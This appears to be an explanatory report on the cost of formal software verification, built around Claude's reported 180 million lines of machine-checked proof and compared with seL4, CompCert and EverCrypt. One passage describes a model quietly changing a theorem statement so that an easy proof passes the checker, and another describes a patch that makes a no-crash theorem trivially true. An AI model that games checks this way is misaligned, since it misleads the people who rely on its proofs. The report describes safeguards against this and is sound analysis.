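# The cost and scale of formal software verification after Claude's 180 million lines of proof

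## The October 2026 claim and what formal verification involves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input and state that the statement covers. Testing, the usual way of finding faults, runs the program on only some inputs. Proofs about serious software go back at least two decades. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists as a landmark CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor) that came with a proof of its correctness in 2005. Galois, a company that does verification work for industry, later proved key properties of cryptographic code that protects the data of hundreds of millions of users, as Dodds (2022) describes in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*. Most software has no proof of any kind. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from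 the makers of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, attributes this largely to cost. It gives the example of CompCert, whose proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler.

On 22 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and a start-up called Theorem announced that Anthropic's language model, Claude, had written about 180 million lines of machine-checked proof for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs build on. According to the introduction of the announcement, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verification used to take experts years of work, which made it impractical for most real projects, but "this is no longer the case".

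### What "feasible" could mean

The word covers at least three claims. The first is that someone can now produce proofs about large amounts of ordinary software, and the proofs themselves are enough to settle that. The second is that the owners of such software could afford the proofs, which depends on what they cost. The third and most ambitious is that ordinary projects will adopt verification, which depends on much besides price. Anthropic declares that verification is no longer impractical for most projects, but the support it offers in the same sentence is that LLMs "can now produce" the proofs, which is only the first claim.

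Press accounts interpreted the news differently. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* for the trade site DevOps.com, focused on cost, writing that verification had been "too expensive for almost everyone" and that the new research suggests a change. Rockweew (2026), in *Claude da Anthropic gera 180 milhões de linhas de prova* for a Brazilian site, used a headline that presents the proofs as a way to guarantee secure code automatically, which is too strong a claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) kept to what Claude had proved, which is that certain small programs that call the libraries end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code), on any input under 64 MB and within a mathematical model of the computer. The libraries may still have other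 bugs.

Ten months before the announcement, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He reasoned that cheaper proofs would let people verify more software, and that the spread of AI-written code would give them a reason to, since a proof could replace human review.

Low cost may not be enough to get verified software adopted, though. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends using AI tools on widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, but it also recommends concrete plans to get the verified code adopted and separate spending on tools that fit into developers' normal work. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, stayed away from formal methods for a long time. Its *Formal methods and the future of programming*, from June 2026, opens with the author recalling 25 years of telling people that the firm was "just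 not interested in formal methods".

### Who is making the claim

Anthropic charges for Claude's work by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, and verification on this scale uses a great many tokens. Theorem sells verification, and describes its business as building AI that can verify programs as well as it can write Python code. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, the company had raised $6 million and was aiming its tools at engineering teams that need guarantees of correctness before they merge changes. Its founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, helped write the October announcement.

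Others who make the same case also have a commercial interest in it. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that verification can scale if AI can automate the proving. A week after Anthropic's announcement, a new company, &Truth, said it had raised $70 million to automate verification (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*).

These interests do not affect whether the proofs are valid. A computer checks them, and Anthropic has published many of them and invited outsiders to repeat the check. It has also published the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, which a company intent on promoting its product would have withheld. The interests matter more for the choice of programs and properties, and for the step from "we did this" to "this is feasible for most projects", which proof checking cannot establish.

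### A loop that must stay inside its array

A very small program is enough to show what a proof involves. An array is a row of numbered cells in a computer's memory. Let the array `a` have n cells, with numbers from 0 to n − 1, and let a program read them in order:

```
i = 0
while i != n:
    read a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The program starts at cell 0, moves up one cell after each reading, and stops when i equals n. Languages such as C don't prevent a faulty loop from reading cell n or cell n + 1, which lie outside the array. The program may then crash or continue with whatever data is there.

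A specification is an exact mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do. For this loop, it could be that 0 ≤ i < n whenever the program reads a[i]. The proof also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Here the invariant can be 0 ≤ i ≤ n. It is true at first because i is 0 and the array's length, n, cannot be negative. On each pass, the program reads a cell only if i ≠ n. Together with i ≤ n, that gives i < n, so the read is inside the array. The program then adds 1 to i. Since i was a whole number below n, i + 1 is at most n, and the invariant is true again for the next pass. This proof covers arrays of any length, whatever they contain.

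The invariant is not in the code, so somebody has to think of it, and a real program has many loops whose invariants are far less obvious than this one. Dafny describes such annotations as a barrier to wider use, because writing them requires a knowledge of logic that most software developers have never needed.

Now suppose that the array holds text in which each character fills two cells, and the program reads only the first cell of each pair. The last line of the loop becomes `i = i + 2`. The program works on every well-formed text, because n is even. A tester could run it on ten thousand such texts without finding a fault. But if a text breaks off in the middle of a character, n is odd. Then i jumps from n − 1 to n + 1 without equalling n, and the program reads past the end of the array. An attempted proof would expose the fault, because its last step now requires that i + 2 ≤ n whenever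 i < n, which is false when i = n − 1.

A fuzz test, which feeds a program large numbers of semi-random inputs to make it crash, would catch this bug quickly. Fuzzing cannot be relied on to catch every bug, because there are too many possible inputs. Eight bytes can take about 1.8 × 10^19 values, and a computer trying a million a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all. For inputs just under 64 MB in size, the number of possibilities has more than 150 million digits. Good fuzz tests choose inputs selectively and find many bugs, but they leave almost every input untried. The libraries in Anthropic's study all come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and Claude still found bugs in them that, in Anthropic's words, "had eluded detection for years".

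### Why a model's wrong proofs do little harm

People write proofs like the one above in a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking proofs. The main ones are Rocq (until recently Coq), Lean and Isabelle. In Lean, the last step of the proof for the original loop looks like this:

```
theorem next_pass (i n : Nat) (h : i < n) : i + 1 ≤ n :=
  Nat.succ_le_of_lt h
```

The first line states that for whole numbers i and n, if i < n then i + 1 ≤ n. The second line is the proof, which applies a fact from Lean's library. If someone changes the 1 to a 2 but keeps the proof, Lean reports an error. Any other proof would also fail, because the statement is now false.

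The proof checker, a small core of the proof assistant, accepts or rejects each step of a proof. Language models can therefore be useful here despite their confident mistakes. Kleppmann points out that a model's invented nonsense does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A model that fails ninety-nine times and succeeds on the hundredth has still produced a valid proof, and the failures only use up tokens and time.

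A model can get around this by changing the statement to be proved, because the checker compares the proof with the statement but does not check whether the statement is the intended one. Faced with the false claim that i + 2 ≤ n, a model could quietly change it to i + 2 ≤ n + 1, which is true and easy to prove but does not show that the loop is safe. Axiom, a company that used AI agents to verify parts of a cryptographic system called OpenVM, guards against this with a separate tool that checks the integrity of the theorem statements.

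A proof therefore depends on a trusted base that it does not itself establish: the specification, the proof checker, and the machine model, which is a mathematical description of how a processor and operating system run a program. The loop shows why the machine model matters. The proof above treats i as a whole number that can grow without limit. If the machine instead keeps i in a single byte, which holds values from 0 to 255, and the array has 300 cells, i climbs to 255, drops back to 0 and never reaches 300. The program stays inside the array, as the specification requires, but runs forever. Andrews and Zhang (2026) account for this in *Formalizing CPython*. When they copy a function of the Python interpreter into Lean, they replace ordinary addition and subtraction with versions that wrap around past 2^64, as the real ones do.

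People can also shrink the trusted base by verifying the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs, instead of the source code. A proof about source code requires its reader to trust the compiler as well. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for working on compiled programs, and Anthropic and Theorem also chose to work at that level. But every machine model leaves some things out. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the model behind Claude's proofs excludes programs that run several threads at once, code that a program loads as it runs, and hardware that misbehaves.

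### Where the money and time go

The cost of verifying a program has five parts, and a saving on one of them need not carry over to the rest.

1. Writing the specification. Somebody has to decide what the program should do and put it exactly. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move here once machines write the proofs. Anthropic and Theorem kept this part small by starting from existing fuzz tests, whose expected outcome (the program does not crash) they turned into a mathematical statement. Functional correctness, the stronger claim that a program does everything its specification says, usually needs a much longer specification.
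2. Modelling the machine. The price depends on the machine. Leip calls the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers notably harder to model than RISC-V, the simpler design that Anthropic and Theorem used. One model can serve every program for that machine, so its cost per program falls as the number of programs grows.
3. Writing the proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that even experts find this slow and prone to error. It is the part that Claude took over.
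4. Checking the proof. A computer has to go through every step, and has to do it again each time somebody wants to confirm the result. Some tools shift work from writing to checking. Dafny, for example, hands many steps to solvers, programs that search for the missing argument by themselves, so that the user writes less and the computer does more on each run.
5. Keeping the proof valid as the code changes. If a programmer rewrites the loop above to run from the last cell to the first, it reads the same cells and the specification stays the same, but the old proof no longer fits. Proofs about compiled programs are more exposed to this, because a new version of the compiler can change the instructions when nobody has touched the source code. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, treats proof repair as a problem of its own, separate from the gap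 between what people want and what they specify.

### What a line of proof measures

The figure of 180 million lines measures the size of Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries, but it is a poor guide to their value. The Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of 2005, has about 60,000 lines. In September 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) puts its length at 13 million lines, compared with 129 pages for Andrew Wiles's original proof. Claude's Fermat proof is therefore about two hundred times as long as the four-colour proof, and the library proofs are nearly fourteen times as long as the Fermat proof, but their value does not increase in the same proportions.

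Line counts are not much better as a guide to cost. Length depends on style, so the Lean proof above takes one line, but the checker would accept a version with fifty needless steps. It also depends on the tool, since a solver can establish without any written proof what would take pages in Rocq. The finished text leaves out the attempts that the checker rejected, even though somebody paid for those tokens too. The scarce resource for CompCert was the time of a few specialists, while for Claude's proofs it was largely computing, which has a different price and a different trend. Within one project that uses one checker and one style of proof, a line count does give a fair idea of how much text the computer has to process.

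## What verification cost when people wrote the proofs

Tools for writing machine-checked proofs about programs are more than forty years old, according to *QED at Large*, a survey of the field by Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues (2020). There are far fewer records of what it costs to use them. The most detailed are for seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system cut down to a few basic jobs such as switching between programs, passing messages and keeping each program out of the others' memory. If the kernel fails, everything running on top of it can fail too.

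### Twenty person-years for one small kernel

Between 2005 and 2009, a team at the Australian research organisation NICTA proved functional correctness for seL4, meaning that the C code can do only what the specification allows. The theorem also rules out crashes, endless loops and buffer overflows, provided the compiler and hardware work properly. It therefore includes the kind of property Claude proved about the libraries, but is much stronger.

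According to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and its proof has 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C, because the team left out the code that starts the machine.

Klein (2014) reports in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. Nine of those 20.5 person-years went into proof libraries, automation, extensions to Isabelle and a mathematical treatment of the C language, all of which other projects could use. The other 11.5 were specific to this kernel.

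The team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language closer to mathematics than C, and translated it automatically into a detailed design in Isabelle. Proving that this design matches the abstract specification took 8 person-years, and proving that the C code matches the design took 3. Writing the specification and setting up the translation took half a person-year.

That half-year understates the work that went into specification. While working on the design proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the design, roughly half of them because of bugs. Klein's breakdown doesn't list this rework separately, so the 8 person-years presumably include it.

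Klein attributes 80% of the design proof's 8 person-years to invariants. That comes to 6.4 person-years, more than half of the work specific to seL4. The array loop needed only a one-line invariant, while seL4 needed more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on each other. One of them is that if object x in the kernel's memory refers to object y, then something in y leads back to x. The kernel relies on this when it deletes an object, to ensure that nothing still points to the memory it is about to reuse. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so adding an invariant can mean new proof work throughout the kernel.

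The code proof also found 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 found through early use of the kernel before the proof began in earnest.

Klein expected that a second kernel of this kind would need only 6 person-years of proof work, or 8 with the kernel itself. Reusing the tools would save 9 of the 20.5 person-years, and the estimate also assumes that experience would nearly halve the remaining 11.5. Klein's earlier paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gives a slightly higher estimate of 8 to 10 person-years for the same team. It also puts the whole project at 25 person-years, because it counts exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. The total effort for seL4 can therefore be given as about 11, 20 or 25 person-years, depending on how much of the research you include.

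Later proofs could build on the first one. The team took 7.4 person-months to prove that programs cannot change data without permission. Klein estimates that proving this directly on the C code would have taken about ten times the effort. Proving confidentiality was harder and took 40.7 person-months. Extending the proof to the compiled program took roughly 2 person-years.

### Dollars per line

Some buyers already pay more per line for software with a high security rating than seL4 cost. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, and the industry's rule of thumb for the second-highest level, EAL6, is $1,000 per line of code. Klein calculates in his 2014 paper that seL4 cost $362 per line, including the kernel's development, and that a second kernel would cost $127. seL4 also has a formal link between its design and its code, which even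 the highest level, EAL7, does not require. An older paper by the seL4 team gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, which Klein calls an "embarrassing typo". Using that figure overstates verification's cost advantage tenfold.

Even with the right number, the comparison is rough. In the earlier paper, Klein admits that it is "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria are mostly about security properties and verification is only one part of getting a certificate. The dollar figures also depend heavily on the price of labour, so person-years are the safer unit. The earlier paper gives $700 per line for 25 person-years, and the later one gives $362 for 22.7. If both divide by 8,700 lines, a person-year costs about $244,000 in the first calculation and $139,000 in the second.

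Verification compared much less favorably with ordinary software development on cost. SLOCCount, which estimates development costs from line counts, gives 4 person-years for a kernel of this size built without any special assurance. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, conclude that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering. That may be acceptable for a helicopter's mission computer, where seL4 has run, but Klein's earlier paper rules the approach out for casual software development.

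### A compiler and some cryptography

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the processor instructions it produces behave as the original C program prescribes. An early version consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about 3 person-years. The compiler itself made up 14% of those lines, or about 5,900. Another 10% defined what programs in the various languages mean, and 76% were proof. In his slides *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011), who led the work, gives 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. By 2018 the total had reached about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

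CompCert translates a program through a chain of intermediate languages, each a little closer to the processor. Each step needs its own proof, so the effort grew with the number of steps. Leroy kept the proofs manageable by using textbook methods from the early 1990s. In his tests, the early version's code ran 12% slower than code from GCC, the standard free compiler, at its second optimisation level.

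Leroy also avoided some proofs. A compiler must decide which values go into the processor's few fast storage slots, and two values that the program needs at the same time cannot share one. This amounts to colouring a graph so that no two neighbours share a colour. Because a good colouring is hard to find but easy to check, Leroy left the search to unverified code and proved only that a small checker rejects every bad colouring.

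EverCrypt is a library of cryptographic routines from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with partners at the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. Its proofs show that the routines compute what their mathematical definitions specify. Microsoft Research's blog post *Project Everest* reports that the project's tools generated the library's 23,000 lines of C and 18,000 lines of assembly code from 107,000 lines of code and proof in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof system. The post puts the effort at roughly three person-years.

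This is remarkably little compared with seL4, but the two figures cover different things. The three person-years cannot include all the work on F*, which had been in development for nearly a decade. The task was also easier because a cipher has a precise definition before anyone starts to verify it, whereas the seL4 team had to write its own specification of what a kernel should do. Code generation also makes the output look large for the effort, since one piece of F* can produce several specialised versions of a routine.

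Amazon's cryptography is a more typical case, because Galois had to verify the code largely as it was. Dodds reports that experienced proof engineers spent about nine person-months verifying two algorithms in the AWS LibCrypto library: AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data, and SHA-384, which computes a fingerprint of it. Galois's proofs usually show that the code has no crashes or memory errors and that it matches a mathematical description of the algorithm, though some hold only for fixed data sizes. Dodds's general rule is that heavily optimised code of this kind takes months of work for thousands of lines. The number of proof lines would be a poor measure of the work here, since Galois leaves as many steps as possible to solvers.

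This code was expensive to verify because programmers had spent years making it faster. Each optimization took it further from the simple version in the specification. Verifying an optimization requires a small theorem stating that the fast code and the plain code give the same result. Solvers handle most of these theorems, but Dodds writes that a few difficult steps account for the overwhelming share of the cost, and that nobody can easily tell in advance which tools those steps will need. That makes it hard to trust a price quote for verifying existing code.

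| | Lines of program | Lines of specification and proof | Person-years | Program lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000 | 20.5 | about 420 |
| CompCert (early version) | 5,900 | 36,000 | 3 | about 2,000 |
| EverCrypt | 41,000 (generated) | 107,000 (with source code) | 3 | about 14,000 |

The last column varies by a factor of more than thirty, partly because the figures count different work, so it doesn't show a thirtyfold rise in productivity. Excluding the reusable tools raises seL4's figure to about 760 lines per person-year, and including the years spent on F* would lower EverCrypt's by an amount that nobody has published. The rest of the gap reflects the kind of program at least as much as the skill of the people. A kernel's parts all share the same memory, while a team can verify a library of ciphers one piece at a time.

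### How effort grows with the proof

The seL4 team kept every version of its proofs, so researchers could measure them. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared the person-weeks spent with the lines of proof produced in nine projects connected with seL4. A proof twice as long took about twice as much work, both for whole projects and for individual people.

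So what makes a proof long? Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked at 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) with about 215,000 lines of proof between them, from seL4 and two other large projects, in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They measured the size of a statement by the number of distinct definitions it involves. If s is that number and L is the length of the proof, they found that

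L ≈ c · s²

where c differs a good deal from project to project. Effort is roughly proportional to L, so a statement that involves twice as many definitions should take about four times as much work.

Because proof length grows with the square of the number of definitions a statement involves, dividing a problem can shorten the proof. One statement involving 100 definitions takes c × 10,000 lines, while ten separate statements involving 10 definitions each take c × 1,000 lines in total. This saves work only if the parts are nearly independent, because somebody still has to prove that they fit together. That may be why kernels take so much effort to verify. According to Klein's earlier paper, microkernels lack the modularity and strong internal abstractions that help verification scale, and application code should be easier. Even so, the paper describes proving functional correctness for systems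 of millions of lines as infeasible with the methods of the time.

In most of the projects, the quadratic rule fitted well only after the researchers had removed definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and nobody knows for certain which definitions those are until the proof exists. Klein and colleagues argue that a good engineer could guess them. They also cite a later study of the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs, in which the rule held for only about 50 of some 200 entries, though many of the best fits were in software verification.

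The rule also doesn't predict the effort needed to verify a whole program. Klein and colleagues found that the length of a specification grows in proportion to the length of the code, and they suggest that effort may therefore grow with the square of the specification's size. If that held at every size, a program ten times as large would take a hundred times as much effort to verify. But the measurements concern single lemmas, and a larger program usually needs more lemmas as well as bigger ones. Klein and colleagues do not offer a predictive model.

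### What happened when verified code changed

After July 2009 the seL4 team had a finished proof and a kernel that people wanted to improve. It set up a system that rechecks all the proofs after every change and reports which parts no longer hold. Finding the damage was therefore automatic, but repairing it was manual, and the cost varied enormously. These are recorded cases from before and after the proof was complete:

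| Change to seL4 | Work on the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, about a day to program | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that bundles existing ones, a day to program | less than a person-week |
| Faster route for common messages | about 5 person-months |
| New way of queuing programs that are ready to run | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message, under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
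| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several person-months to program | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The number of lines changed is a poor predictor of the proof effort. The reply permissions were a small piece of code, yet repairing the proof took 17% as much effort as the team had spent on it up to then. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under tightly controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on that. The new feature created them on the fly. Some of the conditions that the old proof needed were false for the new code, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The new queuing scheme also took a lot of work, because it added an invariant about every program waiting to run, and nearly every part of the scheduler touches that queue.

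A table like this leaves out the changes that developers never made because of the proof upkeep. seL4's developers tested changes in a separate copy of the code and moved them into the main version only after talking to the verification team. In 2014 the fastest unverified version passed a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified one took 227. Klein saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but such optimisations depend on the processor generation and each gains little, so repeating the proof work becomes less and less worthwhile.

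Galois designed its proofs for a team that would not wait for them. The proofs run automatically with every change to the customer's code, and Dodds mentions one that had run for over four years and hundreds of changes. Many small edits need no repair because the solver finds a new argument. Computing time is tightly limited, since engineering teams generally allow less than an hour for such checks, and often less than 20 minutes. A large proof may need several hours, so Galois then has to split it into parts that run in parallel or speed up its own tools. Dodds expects engineers to switch off a proof if it blocks a release for no good reason.

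Verification also saved the seL4 team some work. Programmers normally spend much of their time fixing bugs, but the team reported that it no longer had to do this for the verified code.

### Why these records flatter human verification, and where they don't

The people behind these projects mostly chose or built programs that they could verify. seL4's programmers avoided features of C that complicate proofs, including `goto` and calls through function pointers. They also made 54 changes to the finished C code just to make the proof easier. CompCert's author wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language. An open-source image library was not written to make proofs easier, and Dodds finds existing systems dramatically harder to verify than systems built for verification.

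Successful projects are also the ones with clear records of the effort they took. In the 1970s a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a secure version of Unix. After 5 person-years it had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. Project Everest began with a five-year plan and 25 researchers and engineers interested in taking part. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) lists many achievements, but the team never completed the machine-checked proof of the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a website agree on their encryption keys. EverCrypt's three person-years do not include the work on that unfinished proof.

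The records may also overstate what verification cost, because much of the recorded effort was research. People were inventing methods, writing papers and training newcomers at the same time. The counts are also rough. Klein describes the 20.5 person-years as mostly conservative estimates. For some later proofs, the team went back and counted each contributor's weeks, and a few of the totals were lower than those it had published before.

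Nearly all the effort data also concern functional correctness, so they are hard to apply to proofs of weaker properties. The earlier Klein paper mentions Verve, a kernel whose makers proved only that it uses memory and data types safely, with much less effort than a full correctness proof takes, but it gives no figure. Dodds warns against assuming that such proofs are easy, because in Galois's projects much of the technical risk comes in showing that the code is free of memory errors, before functional correctness is considered.

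A count of person-years leaves out how many people were able to do the work. A company with plenty of money could hire people for twenty person-years of ordinary programming, but it might not have found anyone to write proofs of this kind. In 2022 Dodds still described teams able to produce them as uncommon, and saw the need to train many more people as a limit on how far verification could spread.

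### What solvers had already made cheaper

Automated solvers did much of the routine work long before language models could write proofs. A programmer using Dafny, or Verus, a newer tool for Rust programs, writes the code along with its specification and the necessary invariants. The tool turns these into many small logical formulas and passes them to a solver. For the array loop, a person would supply the invariant and the solver would do the rest.

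Project Everest shows how much labour an automated solver can save. Its code and proofs had grown to 1.3 million lines of F* by 2025, and the Project Everest Team report that in a complete build, the solver proves about 622,000 separate obligations in about two hours on a server running 24 threads. If a person needed one minute for each, the work would take more than 10,000 hours, or between five and six years full-time, and part of it would have to be repeated after each change.

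For a few narrow tasks, writing a proof had come to require almost no human effort. EverParse, another product of the project, takes a description of a data format and generates a C program that reads the format, along with a proof that the program reads it safely. An engineer who can describe the format needs no proof skills. Since 2021, the layer of Microsoft's Azure cloud that connects virtual machines has used such programs to check the headers of every network message. The seL4 team had a smaller tool of this type that generated code for packing data into individual bits and proved the code correct.

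Experience also lowered costs. Galois's proof for the cryptographic library blst was about ten times as complex as its early work for Amazon, and Dodds attributes this progress to many small improvements in tools and habits over five years.

Solvers reduced some kinds of work more than others. A solver can check an invariant but usually cannot find one, and invariants had taken the largest share of the effort at seL4. Solver-based proofs can also be unstable. A trivial edit may change the solver's search, so that a proof that succeeded yesterday fails today even though the program is still correct. The engineer then has to work out whether the problem lies in the code, the annotations or the search. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users about large projects. Dafny's automation is meant for programmers who are not experts in formal methods, but the researchers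 describe tools of this kind as still little used in real software development because they take so much effort to apply.

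## What Claude proved in 123 libraries, and how large the proofs are

Because Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from existing fuzz tests, each of Claude's theorems covers only what somebody once thought worth fuzzing.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, while a library offers functions, so somebody has to write a small program that connects the two. This is the entry point. cJSON, a small C library for the JSON data format, has one that works roughly like this:

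```
if the input has 4 bytes or fewer: stop
if the last byte is not zero: stop
if any of the first 4 bytes is not '0' or '1': stop
read the rest of the input as JSON
if that fails: stop
write the JSON back out as text
release the memory
```

The first four bytes are switches for options such as indentation. The theorem is about this same program.

Anthropic and Theorem compile the entry point and the library into a single program of RISC-V instructions. Claude then tries to prove in Rocq that this program ends normally in the machine model. If the program crashes on some input, no valid proof exists, so Claude patches the code and proves the theorem for the patched version.

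### The exact guarantee

Let P be the compiled program and x its input. Let e be one possible environment, meaning a particular layout of the program's memory and a particular series of responses from the operating system. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifications for verification by AI agents, describes a property that comes to this:

for every x smaller than 64 MB and every e that the model allows, there is a number k such that P exits normally after k steps, with no memory error or failed assertion on the way.

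Fuzzing cannot establish the "every x" part or the "every e" part. Linux places a program's data at different addresses from run to run, and a request to the operating system can succeed, fail or succeed only partly. A fuzzer tests only the few combinations that occur on its own machine. The model does fix some conditions, though. EconoTimes mentions a fixed memory budget, so the theorem doesn't cover a machine that gives the program less memory.

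The theorem does not limit k. A library that compares every byte of its input with every other byte would make about 4 × 10^15 comparisons on a 64 MB input, which would take 47 days at a billion per second. This library would satisfy the theorem, but an attacker could use it to tie up a server.

Most people will also never run the program that the theorem is about, because their computers have x86 or ARM processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. A library that is safe on one processor is usually safe on another, but not always. In C, for example, whether a single character can have a negative value depends on the platform. A byte of 200 normally counts as 200 on RISC-V Linux but as −56 on x86 Linux. If a program uses that character to look something up in a table of 256 cells, it will read cell 200 on RISC-V, but on x86 it will read cell −56, which lies outside the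 table. The x86 version would therefore be faulty even if Claude had proved the RISC-V version safe.

On 30 October 2026, Leip announced a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. The security company Zellic, which produced it with its partner V12, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The project is separate from Claude's, so it doesn't extend Claude's theorems to x86.

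The entry point narrows the guarantee further. C programs mark the end of a text with a zero byte, and cJSON's ordinary reading function looks for that byte to find the text's length. The entry point stops if the zero is missing. If another program passes cJSON a text without it, the library can read past the end, and the proof about the entry point would still be valid. The entry point also never calls cJSON's functions for comparing or copying documents, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Pre-QED* suggests that fuzz tests may be a poor fit for verification, and gaps like these support that view.

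Some entry points do test more than survival. One for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and fail an assertion if the output differs from the input. Proving that the assertion never fails means proving that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every x under 64 MB. That is part of functional correctness, and it costs nothing extra to specify. It is only a part, because a library in which both functions return their input unchanged would pass too.

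### Bugs and patches

OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of them, CVE-2026-56132, is a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The total also includes logic errors, so not all of the errors are vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

Proofs are good at finding faults that appear only with long inputs. Fuzzers mostly try short ones, because a computer can run more of them per second. Suppose a library reserves 100 bytes of memory for each item in its input and stores the total in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. With 42,949,673 items the total should be 4,294,967,300, but it wraps around to 4. The library reserves 4 bytes and then starts writing more than 4 billion bytes into them. If each item takes up one byte of the input, only a file of about 43 MB or more will trigger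 the fault, so a fuzzer that tries inputs of a few thousand bytes will never find it. Anyone trying to prove the theorem will find the fault at the multiplication, because the proof requires the total to stay below 2^32 and nothing in the code ensures that.

The patches are harder to assess than the bugs. If Claude fixed a bug by making the library reject every input, the no-crash theorem would be true and very easy to prove. A less extreme patch might reject some valid files along with the dangerous ones. The proof checker can't catch either problem, since the theorem usually doesn't require the library to do anything useful. Somebody has to read the patch, or at least run the library's ordinary tests on the new version. The theorem applies to the patched code, so people who install the library don't benefit from it until the maintainers accept the patch.

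### Why the proofs are so long

OpenNET and *Pre-QED* both give the length of a proof for one program as about 600,000 lines of Rocq. According to OpenNET, such a program has 18,000 RISC-V instructions, so the proof has about 33 lines per instruction. Dividing 180 million lines by 239 entry points gives a higher average, about 750,000 lines, so some proofs are presumably much longer than the typical one.

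seL4's proof has about 27 lines for each line of C it covers. If a line of C compiles to five instructions (a rough guess, since the number varies a lot), Claude's proofs have around 165 lines for each line of C, and they mostly prove a much weaker property.

Part of the reason is that machine code leaves so much to spell out. Here is the loop that reads an array, in RISC-V instructions, for cells of one byte each:

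```
loop:  beq   t0, a1, done    # if i = n, go to done
       add   t1, a0, t0      # t1 = start of the array + i
       lbu   t2, 0(t1)       # read the byte at address t1
       addi  t0, t0, 1       # i = i + 1
       j     loop            # go back to the top
done:
```

In the source code, the read was safe because i < n. The machine code has no array, only a starting address to which the processor adds i. The proof therefore has to show that this sum doesn't wrap past 2^64 and that the resulting address is within the array. It also has to track what each instruction leaves unchanged, because a later step may depend on a register or a piece of memory last changed a thousand instructions earlier. To show that the loop ends, it needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass, such as n − i. These steps aren't difficult, but they make the proof longer.

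Much of a program's code also comes from outside the library under test. These programs are statically linked, so each one contains its own copy of every routine it uses. cJSON uses the standard C library to reserve memory and to convert text like "0.1" into a binary number and back. Those conversions are more intricate than most of cJSON's own code. Claude can't assume that they work, because they are part of the program that the theorem describes, so a proof about a small library can easily consist mostly of proofs about code from outside it.

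Different libraries share many routines, so the total includes a good deal of repetition. If a proof about the routine that reserves memory took 20,000 lines, for example, repeating it for 239 programs would take nearly 4.8 million. *Pre-QED* lists proof reuse across shared code among the ways the method still has to develop. Reuse is harder with compiled programs because the same routine ends up at a different address in each one, and the instructions that refer to addresses change with it, so an old proof may need some adjustment.

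Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a much larger figure for this project, a billion lines of Rocq. That presumably counts everything Claude wrote, including failed attempts and drafts it later replaced. If so, less than a fifth of the text ended up in the finished proofs.

Hardly anyone needs to read even that fifth, because according to *Pre-QED* the proofs require essentially no manual review as long as the trusted base is right. To know what Claude proved about a library, a person has to read the entry point, which is often less than a page, and understand the model of RISC-V and Linux.

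### A compression format and a Python interpreter

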